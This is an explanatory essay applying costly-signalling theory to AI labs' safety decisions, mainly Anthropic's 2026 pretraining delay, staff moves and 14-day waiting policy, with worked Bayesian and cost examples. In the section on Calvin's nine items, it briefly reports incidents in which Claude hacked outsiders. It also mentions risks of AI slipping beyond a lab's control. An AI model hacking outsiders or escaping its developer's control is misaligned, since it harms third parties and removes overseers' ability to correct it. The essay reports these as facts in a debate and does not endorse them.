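# Costly safety decisions by AI labs and what they show about motives

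## What a costly signal is and which companies send them

A costly signal is an action that reveals something about whoever takes it, because a different kind of actor would not find it worth the sacrifice. Economists developed the idea to explain how job applicants prove their ability to employers, and political scientists use it to explain why governments believe some threats and promises but not others. It entered discussions of artificial intelligence because several companies building the most advanced systems say safety is a main reason they exist. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

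Outsiders can't tell whether an AI company cares about safety just by reading its claims. A company that cares has good reason to say so, but one that only wants to look as if it cares will say much the same thing, because a reputation for caution helps with customers, recruits and regulators. Outsiders therefore look at what a company gives up, such as products it holds back or customers it turns away.

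### Why a price can separate two kinds of actor

The economist Michael Spence set out the formal argument in 1973. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see how long the applicant studied. To simplify the argument, he assumed that education does not make workers more productive and is harder for some people than for others.

Suppose an able worker is worth $200,000 to an employer over the length of a contract, and a less able one $100,000. A year of study costs the able worker $20,000 in fees, time and effort, and the less able worker $40,000, because the work is harder for them. Employers offer $200,000 to anyone with a three-year degree and $100,000 to everyone else. The degree raises either worker's pay by $100,000, but it costs the able worker $60,000 and the less able worker $120,000, so only the able worker enrols. Employers can therefore rely on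 the degree to identify able workers, even though it taught them nothing useful.

With these numbers, the degree separates able from less able applicants only if it lasts between two and a half and five years. If it took two years, the less able worker would pay only $80,000 and would also enrol, so employers would learn nothing from the certificate. If it took six, even the able worker would find it too expensive.

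The reasoning applies to an AI company with one change. Delaying a product costs a sincere company and an insincere one roughly the same revenue, but the sincere company also values the reduction in risk for its own sake. Call the cost of the decision C, the commercial advantage it brings B, and the value a sincere company puts on the added safety S. An insincere company goes ahead only if B is greater than C, while a sincere one goes ahead if B + S is greater than C. The decision therefore distinguishes the two only when C lies between B and B + S. Both kinds of company will make a sacrifice that pays for itself, and probably neither will make one that would ruin the business, so refusing a ruinous sacrifice is poor evidence of bad faith.

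Biologists had a similar argument about animal signals. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of health because it is a handicap, and Alan Grafen gave the proposal a mathematical form in 1990. Later theorists showed that a signal stays honest when its costs or benefits differ between strong and weak animals. Honest animals may therefore waste nothing, although many readers had concluded from the earlier work that honesty requires waste. Likewise, a large financial loss alone doesn't prove a company's sincerity; we also need to ask whether a cynical company would have accepted the same loss.

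Cheap talk, by contrast, is a statement that is as easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. It can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge can usually believe each other's hand signals. A company that wants light regulation and the regulator deciding whether to grant it don't share a goal in this way. People often use "signalling" for any showy gesture, a habit the forum post *You can’t signal to rubes* criticises. In the theory, a signal is something a suspicious audience has reason to believe, so a gesture that works only on gullible people is a trick rather than a signal.

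### Four ways of paying

In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this theory to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it mostly for governments that might misread one another, but one of its three case studies covers companies releasing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a "political, reputational, or monetary" price if it backs down. Taken literally, this definition is too narrow because it leaves out costs that the sender incurs whatever it does afterwards, and two of the report's own four mechanisms involve such costs.

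Those mechanisms come from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a study in international relations. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon had distinguished two kinds of signal, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek noticed that they differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two yes-or-no properties gives four mechanisms, two of which nobody had named.

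*Tying hands* means making a commitment that harms the sender later, and only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. The best-known such commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic gave up little by publishing the rules, but if it ignores or weakens them, staff, customers and journalists can hold the text against it. The damage depends on how much people care, and Anthropic can also rewrite the text, as it did in February 2026.

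*Sunk costs* are costs that the sender pays at the outset and cannot recover, whatever it does later. CSET gives the example of large investments in facilities for testing AI. Lost sales are also sunk costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the company's 2022 decision to hold back Claude "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*).

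*Instalment costs* are fixed costs that fall due in the future. CSET's example is accounting for how data centres use AI chips, with tools that somebody has to keep running year after year. Quek uses the example of a military base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. The sender of such a signal may stop paying. Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team working on the control of highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that Leike had concluded management did not intend to give the team the resources it had promised. Quek proposes backing the instalments with some form of tied hands, so that the sender is penalised for stopping.

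*Reducible costs*, the least intuitive of the four, are costs the sender bears now but can partly offset later by keeping its word. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantánamo Bay, which was disruptive but would have reduced American losses in a war. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can follow. Such research makes it cheaper for a lab to keep a promise to inspect each model before release. A lab that skips the inspections forgoes that saving, but the research may still improve its products, which would benefit even an insincere lab.

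Most decisions mix several of these. The revenue a company loses during an announced delay is a sunk cost, and the announcement also ties the company's hands, because people will notice if it ends the delay early.

Quek also tested how believable each kind of signal is. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online about a Country X that threatens war over territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

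| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping one's word? | Mean rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost raised credibility for only one of the four mechanisms, reducible costs. The slight dips in credibility at cost 2 could be due to chance, but they fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and even a high instalment cost was not clearly more credible than no cost. Participants were also fairly trusting of words alone, as 54 per cent of those who read about a threat with a sunk cost of zero still found it credible.

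These were strangers judging imaginary countries, and their ratings measure what people believe, which may not be what is true. An earlier study by Quek, from 2016, shows how much the two can differ. Players randomly assigned high resolve sank costs more often, so the signal was informative, but the players who saw it were no more likely to give way.

The theory also assumes that the sender stays the same. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four mechanisms to how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and it identifies two difficulties that seem to apply to companies as well. First, the people in charge change, and so do their aims. Second, the stakes grow, so a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial once AI has made its owner far richer. A start-up's sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence about the same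 firm once it is much larger and has different directors. A theory built for states also may not fit firms neatly. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* includes a warning that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

### The companies

These companies build, or hope to build, frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one starts with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of data, much of it text. Shorter stages then turn the result into a usable assistant. Pretraining takes so much computing power that only a company with large revenues or rich backers can afford it. A safety-motivated lab is therefore in an awkward position, because its safety research may give it reason to interrupt the business that pays for that research.

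OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to generate financial returns, as Axios recalled in *The death of AI idealism* (2026). In May 2026, Altman testified in a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He said the founders had also felt that no single person should control artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the jury that commercial products needed huge computing power but that the mission did not necessarily need it. In a fair reply, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported, OpenAI's lawyer said that the nonprofit now holds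 a stake worth an estimated $200 billion and that it is hard to name anything in its mission it can't afford to pursue.

Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Their stated reasoning is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that members of the group had first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes the departure weaker evidence of concern for safety.

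*Decoding Intentions* compared OpenAI with Anthropic, criticising the hype around ChatGPT and praising Anthropic for having held Claude back, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman objected that criticism from a director would look bad during a federal investigation of the company, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Toner says he then lied to other directors to get her removed. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The report aggravated the dispute more than it caused it. Toner blames years of dishonesty by Altman, and Sutskever, then also a director, later testified that he had spent a year gathering proof of it, according to the headline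 of The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

Google DeepMind fits the label of safety-motivated lab more loosely. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the scientific aim to "solve intelligence", though they also shared a concern about safety. Legg said in 2011 that AI was the risk that concerned him most this century. Google bought the company in 2014. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis still warns that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. DeepMind's sacrifices are harder to interpret than those of the other labs because the money belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its income from other businesses.

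Safe Superintelligence is the youngest of the four and has made the starkest promise. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, after leaving OpenAI. They announced a single goal and a single product, a safe AI far more capable than any human, and said that their business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. That appears to mean giving up years of revenue. But investors valued the company at a reported $32 billion in April 2025, when it had nothing to sell, so the promise evidently had not hurt the business.

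## How far a sacrifice should change one's view of a motive

To judge what a sacrifice shows about a motive, we have to ask whether people without that motive would also have made it. Investors rewarded the promise made by Safe Superintelligence's founders so generously that insincere founders could have made the same one. The founders may be sincere, but outsiders learn little about their sincerity from the promise.

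Three main kinds of company might make a costly safety decision. A sincere company values lower risk for its own sake and will pay for it. A profit-seeking company markets itself as safe and makes a sacrifice only when it expects to earn the money back. A company with mixed motives cares about the risks but compromises on safety when it becomes too expensive. The last description probably fits most large firms, because their founders, investors and staff want different things.

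### When the price separates them

The *gross cost* of a decision, C, is the revenue, time, allies or staff the company loses, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The *private benefit*, B, is anything it gains, such as customers, recruits or favourable rules. The *net cost* is C − B. All three are the amounts the company could have expected when it decided, so a gamble on good publicity doesn't count as a sacrifice just because the publicity never came.

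A sacrifice distinguishes a sincere company from a profit-seeking one only when its net cost is above zero and no more than S, the value the sincere company puts on the added safety.

Suppose a lab delays a model by two weeks to finish its safety tests. It loses $60 million in sales but expects $20 million in new business from customers who like its caution. A lab that sincerely values the extra safety at $100 million would accept the net cost of $40 million, while a lab seeking only profit would release the model on time.

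Now suppose the lab publicly turns down a $2 billion contract, and management expects the refusal to bring in $2.5 billion from admiring customers. A profit-seeking company would turn the contract down too, so the refusal shows nothing about motives, even though it looks like a far bigger sacrifice.

Finally, suppose critics ask the lab to withdraw its best model for a year. That would cost $10 billion, earn $1 billion in goodwill and avert risks that a sincere company would pay $3 billion to avoid. Both sincere and insincere companies would refuse, so outsiders again learn nothing from the decision.

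The delay in the first example also sets a minimum for S. A company that knowingly accepts a net cost of $40 million must value the safety at $40 million or more, which rules out a pure profit-seeker. Only a net cost above $50 million would rule out a company with mixed motives whose S is $50 million. The size of a sacrifice therefore matters, provided we measure it after subtracting the benefits.

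### From an act to a degree of belief

Outsiders rarely know B well enough to be certain that a profit-seeking company would have refused. At best, they can estimate how often such a company would have acted the same way, then use Bayes' rule to turn that estimate into a degree of belief about the motive.

In a simplified case with no mixed motives, 100 companies are sincere and 100 are profit-seeking, so a company drawn at random has a 50 per cent chance of being sincere. All 200 face the same decision. Eighty of the sincere companies make the sacrifice, and so do 40 of the profit-seeking ones, because the private benefit covers their cost. A sincere company is twice as likely to make the sacrifice, so the sacrifice has a *likelihood ratio* of 2. Of the 120 companies that made it, 80 are sincere, so learning that a company made the sacrifice should raise our belief that it is sincere from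 50 to 67 per cent.

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 2, even odds become 2 to 1. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 2 to 9, which is 18 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a sacrifice counts as evidence and still disagree about the company's motive.

A second sacrifice usually adds less than the first. Suppose the second would also have a likelihood ratio of 2 if we saw it alone. If the two acts were independent, 64 of the sincere companies and 16 of the profit-seeking ones would make both, and our belief would reach 80 per cent. But the 40 profit-seeking companies that made the first sacrifice have customers or recruits who reward caution and will probably reward it again, so these companies are more likely than other profit-seeking ones to make the second.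 If 25 of them do, then 64 of the 89 companies with two sacrifices are sincere, and our belief rises only from 67 to 72 per cent. If 32 of them do, the second sacrifice adds nothing. We learn more from a second sacrifice of a different kind, especially one that annoys the people who applauded the first.

### Image and imitation

People do good deeds partly to look good. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Bénabou and Tirole worked out how this affects what an observer can infer. In their model, people give until the cost of giving a little more equals the sum of the material reward, the gain in reputation, and how much they care about the cause. An observer who sees how much someone gave can infer the total but not its parts.

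Publicity generally encourages giving, but if some people care more about their image than others, it also gives observers more reason to suspect that any particular gift was for show. In the model, making an already very public act eight times as visible doubles the incentive to give for the sake of reputation, but each extra dollar given should then raise an observer's opinion of the giver's motives only a quarter as much. People most admire anonymous donations, which typically make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

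Material rewards can also cast doubt on a motive. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52 per cent agreed when there was no payment, 30 per cent when the payment was about $7, and 53 per cent when they could pass the money to a cancer charity. The payment made no clear difference to men. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the money made generosity look like greed, and giving it away removed the suspicion. A lab can do something similar by not advertising a sacrifice, which gives up part of B, but outsiders can count the sacrifice only if somebody later uncovers it.

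The desire to look good can also motivate real sacrifices. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, argues that Anthropic, where he used to work, will do whatever increases its power unless that would make it look like the villain. In his account, its people want to look good to themselves, to each other, to thinkers they admire and to history, and the company has made "serious sacrifices" for that purpose rather than fooling the public with empty gestures. How much a company gives up on balance therefore can't show whether it is sincere, because either motive could lead it to give up a lot. Sacrifices that few people would notice or understand should be better evidence of sincerity, because a company concerned with its image has less reason to make them.

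Another difficulty is that an insincere actor may protect a valuable reputation for years. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the standard model. A monopolist faces a series of possible challengers, each of which can enter its market or stay out. Fighting a challenger costs an ordinary monopolist money, so it would give way in a single encounter. A "strong" monopolist prefers to fight. The challengers can't tell which type they face, but they can see how the monopolist acted before.

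An ordinary monopolist then imitates a strong one, because giving way once would reveal its type and encourage every later challenger to enter. Kreps and Wilson calculate that even if challengers see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong, an ordinary one will fight as long as more than ten encounters remain. During that period both types would fight, so a fight has a likelihood ratio of 1.

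Challengers can learn about a monopolist from its behaviour only near the end of a series of encounters, when it has little reason left to protect its reputation. In one example, challengers initially see a 10 per cent chance that the monopolist is strong. If someone enters when three encounters remain, a strong monopolist always fights and an ordinary one fights a third of the time. If challengers see a fight, they raise their estimate to 25 per cent.

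An AI company that expects to need the trust of regulators and recruits for another decade is in the same position as the monopolist early on. B should include the future value of the company's reputation, which may be large enough to outweigh a long series of real losses. We should therefore learn most from what the company does when an immediate gain is worth more than its reputation could still earn.

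The comparison isn't exact. In the model, the imitator rarely has to take a loss because challengers mostly stay away, whereas a lab has to turn down money repeatedly. Kreps and Wilson also concede that they made reputation unusually easy to destroy, and that its strong effect seems to depend on this. Real audiences forgive some lapses, so an insincere company has less reason to keep up an expensive act, and each sacrifice is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than it would be in the model.

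### Two lists of nine

In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and a critic of the company each listed nine things it had done, and they drew opposite conclusions. The quarrel began when the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the main objections one by one and promised some changes. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the answer missed the central fault, that the company had circulated such a weak bill at all. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

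Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out Calvin's list in full. Four items concern the race to build stronger AI:

- an in-house team designing chips
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- heavy internal spending on computing to speed up AI research
- Claude's "lead" role in 26 per cent of AI development tasks

Two more concern Anthropic's own rules. The company had removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally, and had added a weaker framework that set no binding rules for models it uses internally. The last three were a letter to Congress, later retracted, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; and the draft bill.

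Amodei replied on 21 October with nine "commercially costly" decisions from the same year, which he said far outweighed Calvin's:

- helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law
- strict safeguards against biological misuse
- delaying the general release of its Mythos models
- publishing an essay in favour of regulation
- clashing with the US Department of War
- supporting export controls on chips
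- refusing to sell to companies controlled from China
- publishing long reports on its models
- giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund

Neither man drew a fair sample or claimed to. If each of the imaginary companies had 50 chances to make a sacrifice, the sincere one would take about 40 and pass up 10, while the profit-seeking one would take about 20 and pass up 30. A defender of either company could list nine sacrifices, and a critic could list nine failures. The existence of both lists is therefore almost no evidence about which kind of company Anthropic is. To judge that, we need to know the proportion of chances it took, which neither list gives.

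Amodei also argued that somebody could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. He is right that being able to tell a cynical story proves nothing, but the same is true of flattering stories, which people can tell about almost any decision, including most of Calvin's nine. We have to check either kind of story against the numbers, and in particular ask whether a profit-seeking company could have expected B to cover C.

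Mowshowitz accepted that the nine decisions were substantial sacrifices for Anthropic and didn't think any of them were "nefarious schemes". He added that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. This qualification weakens the evidence more than it may seem to. If there was an even chance that circumstances would have forced any company to make a given sacrifice, 90 of the 100 sincere companies and 70 of the 100 profit-seeking ones would make it. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, and a 50 per cent belief that a company is sincere rises only to 56 per cent. Bénabou and Tirole derive the same effect, and also its counterpart, that people deserve less blame for not giving when they may have had no opportunity to give.

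Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items on Calvin's list better. He defended the two rule changes as necessary for flexibility and described the first four items as ordinary business. This reflects his "race to the top" strategy, the idea that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He says this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

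That belief changes the separating condition. If a company thinks its own lead makes the world safer, it will see losing ground as a danger in itself. The value S of any sacrifice that sets it back then shrinks, perhaps to nothing. On chips, computing power and research speed, a sincere company with this belief would behave much like a profit-seeking one, so Calvin's first four items are weak evidence against Anthropic's sincerity. But the same belief can excuse a great deal, as Zarkesh (2026) describes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, left about two years later, and still thinks its founding premise was sincere, but was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might put the company behind.

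### Drawing a fair sample

In a fairer test, an assessor would set a rule for choosing decisions before looking at how they turned out. The rule might cover every frontier model the company finished in a given period, every change to its safety policy, every AI bill on which it took a position, and every large customer whose plans raised a safety question. Neither the company nor its critics should write the rule. Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies cannot choose which of their actions carry ethical information, because others can draw conclusions from anything visible. Rosenstock also warns that a signal can lose its meaning once people know it is rewarded. A company that knows outsiders count published safety reports can publish more of them, so the sample should include decisions that nobody was expected to score.

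The sample must also include sacrifices the company declined to make, because a refusal can be more informative than a sacrifice. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 sincere companies and 60 of the 100 profit-seeking ones declined. Learning that a company declined therefore lowers the probability that it is sincere from 50 per cent to 25 per cent, a bigger change than the rise to 67 per cent if it made the sacrifice.

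Refusals are harder to find because companies seldom announce them. One way to find them is to look at what rivals did. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, with no assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls these figures some of the most closely guarded information at the leading labs. Every other lab could have made the same disclosure first. But Zarkesh notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit if the industry agrees to pace its progress by this measure, so an assessor would have to estimate B here too.

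Another method is to ask what a company's stated beliefs would require of it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) argues that people who choose to build superintelligence must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. In his account, Amodei missed an easy chance in September 2026 by changing the subject when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. A frank answer might have alarmed customers and investors, so it is reasonable to include this episode in the sample. Soares's general standard is less useful for judging motives. Hardly any company, however sincere, does everything in its power, so the standard does little to distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

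An assessor should also exclude opportunities that weren't real, such as a sale the law already forbade, and should group together decisions that share a cause. Calvin's first four items all follow from the choice to compete at the frontier. Two of Amodei's, the support for chip controls and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, fit a single view of China. Counting the decisions in each group as independent evidence would repeat the mistake of multiplying correlated likelihood ratios.

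Timing also matters, because a company might sincerely plan to make its sacrifices late. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's overall conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. If that is right, a shortage of early sacrifices is weak evidence of bad faith. But CA23 also expects the lead to be less than a month. If so, the company would have very little time to give up when it paused.

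## How to estimate what a decision cost, with the training delays of 2026 as the example

We can infer little about a company's motives, even from a fair sample of its decisions, until we know roughly what each decision cost. The company usually gives the first estimate, and it has a reason to make that estimate high. An outsider can check the figure in five steps, each with a common error.

1. *Fix what would have happened otherwise.* People often take the company's earlier schedule as the alternative, but schedules also slip for technical and commercial reasons.
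2. *Count the losses in revenue, time, allies and staff.* The usual error is to count one loss twice. A late product and the sales it missed in the meantime are mostly the same loss.
3. *Scale the losses to the company's size.* Large sums impress readers even when they are small for the company. Losing $100 million could finish a start-up, but a firm with sales of $80 billion a year takes that much in half a day.
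4. *Use what the managers could know when they decided.* The error here is hindsight, such as treating a lucky rise in the share price as part of the plan.
5. *Ask whether the act was voluntary.* Many people look only for a legal order. An accident or a threat from officials can also leave a company with little choice.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The essay is mainly a proposal for legislation, but Amodei also announced several new steps that the company was taking on its own.

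In the best-known case, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. She also reported that more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, were moving from teams that build models to safety and security work, and that dozens of others had moved in recent months.

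Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build stronger successors, which then do the same.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay and the staff moves were already under way, but he described the 14-day wait as an experiment, so an assessor has to separate what Anthropic has already given up from what it may give up later. The wait will not delay Anthropic until it finishes training another model that advances the frontier, and the company could drop the experiment before then.

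### What would have happened in November

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the paragraph on the delay from Amodei's essay to the forum LessWrong the day the essay appeared, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing". The later stages of making a model need some of the same chips and people as pretraining. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models, it might have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway. The real delay would then be less than six weeks, and perhaps zero.

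Two other commenters thought a sham unlikely. Jacob Young expected that somebody inside the company would expose it, and Afterimage argued that faking a pause now would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very little gain. Both are good reasons to doubt an outright lie, but weaker reasons to doubt a half-truth. Suppose the November start was already going to slip by three weeks because the data weren't ready. The safety decision would then have caused only the other three weeks of delay, and employees would have no lie to expose.

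Dated internal plans and chip reservations would show how much the decision delayed training. Without them, the estimate should be a range from no delay to the full delay. It should probably lean towards the full delay, because Amodei gave a specific starting month and many employees know whether it is true.

The alternative also has to include the competition. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same post, pointed out that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn. Neither company fell behind the other, but Anthropic still gave up six weeks of relative position. OpenAI would have lost that time whatever Anthropic did, so Anthropic would have pulled ahead if it had trained on schedule. The decision was less dangerous, though, because Anthropic's main rival had just slowed down too.

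### Counting and scaling the losses

The delay doesn't reduce current sales, because it doesn't affect the models Anthropic already offers (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company loses revenue later, when the next model reaches customers late. For scale, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to a Chinese market note (金融界, 2026, *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方*).

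Six weeks of that revenue comes to $9.3 billion, but a six-week delay costs Anthropic less than that because customers will go on paying for the existing models. The company loses only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in, and nobody outside the company knows how much that is. The delay costs about $1.9 billion if the new model would raise revenue by a fifth, and less than $500 million if it would raise revenue by a twentieth.

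Anthropic may recover part of this, because it can use the chips meant for pretraining to serve customers or run experiments. It may also lose more, if customers who want the best model sign long contracts with a competitor. Even so, a delay of this size could not threaten Anthropic's survival. $1.9 billion is little more than 2 per cent of a year's revenue, and a similarly small share of the $81 billion the company had just raised on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

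The sacrifice looks bigger when measured in time. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half its lead. If the lead is under a month, as CA23 expects it to be when Anthropic finally pauses, six weeks would use up all of it. So Amodei's description is reasonable by the measure he chose. But adding the lost lead to the lost revenue risks counting the same loss twice, because a lead is valuable to a company largely for the customers it attracts. The lost lead is a separate loss only to the extent that Anthropic wants to be ahead for other reasons, such as its belief that a leader has more influence over how others behave.

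We can also compare the delay with a larger pause that a lab could choose. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A lab would halt all its frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research too. Its staff would move to alignment and product work, and training would resume if no other lab followed. Anthropic delayed the start of one pretraining run and continued other research, which is a much smaller step.

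The staff moves are harder to value. The employees came from pretraining, from inference (running finished models) and from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. Anthropic pays their salaries either way, so what it loses is the capabilities work they would otherwise have done. This loss may exceed the loss from the delay, because the earlier group moved indefinitely and the effect could continue long after January. But "more than 100" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people those teams had, or whether Anthropic will hire replacements. If it does, it will mainly have enlarged its safety teams, which costs money but doesn't slow its capabilities work much.

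Anthropic seems to have lost no allies over the delay. It broke no contract and defied no government. Some critics called the steps far too small, but most of them had already lost patience with the company.

### How six weeks can shrink to days

Several people estimated how far the new steps would put off dangerous AI, and their figures are much smaller than the six weeks suggest. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project, a group that builds computer models of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation,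 multiplying 14 days by six more generations of models.

| Step | Estimate by | What it puts off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
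| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 14-day wait for six generations | Häggström | AI beyond Anthropic's control | 84 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The figures from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock are medians or single results from an uncertain model. They measure delays to different milestones, and they don't independently confirm each other because both use work by the AI Futures Project. Häggström deliberately chose assumptions that favor Anthropic, including that nothing improves during each wait, and still found the total pitiful.

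A one-off delay of 42 days can set a lab back by only two or three days, while a wait of 14 days can set it back by a month. A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose a lab's researchers complete one unit of progress a day with their present AI tools, and the next model would make them 6 per cent faster. If that model arrives 42 days late, they keep working with the old tools and lose only the extra 6 per cent, or about 2.5 units. At the faster pace, they make that up in less than two and a half days.

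Now suppose that AI does most of the research and each new model doubles its speed. With a 14-day wait, the lab loses 14 units of progress, which takes seven days to make up at the doubled pace. Repeated for four models, the waits delay the final result by four weeks. The wait has more effect here because it recurs with every model and delays the process that speeds up research.

The result depends heavily on how much the delayed model would have helped. If that model would have doubled the speed of research, starting it six weeks late would set research back three weeks instead of two days. The AI Futures Project's low figure therefore makes sense only if a lab can make most of the same progress without a new round of pretraining. Lifland thinks the project's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay.

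These estimates describe effects on the world, so it would be a mistake to use them as the cost to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped for a year and its rivals did not, it could lose most of its customers while dangerous AI arrived on almost the same date. But a rule that held every lab back by six months would slow AI development considerably and might cost each lab little, because none would fall behind the others.

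The cost to the company is what matters for judging motives. The delay to the world affects how much good the decision did, and therefore S, the value a sincere company would put on it. But S also depends on how the company uses the time. Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for improving security and alignment. If Anthropic uses them to make its weights much harder to steal, the time could be well spent even though dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Amodei has also argued that slowing down is beneficial in itself, however. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and conclude that his present proposals would not provide anything close to that much time.

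### The share price on the day

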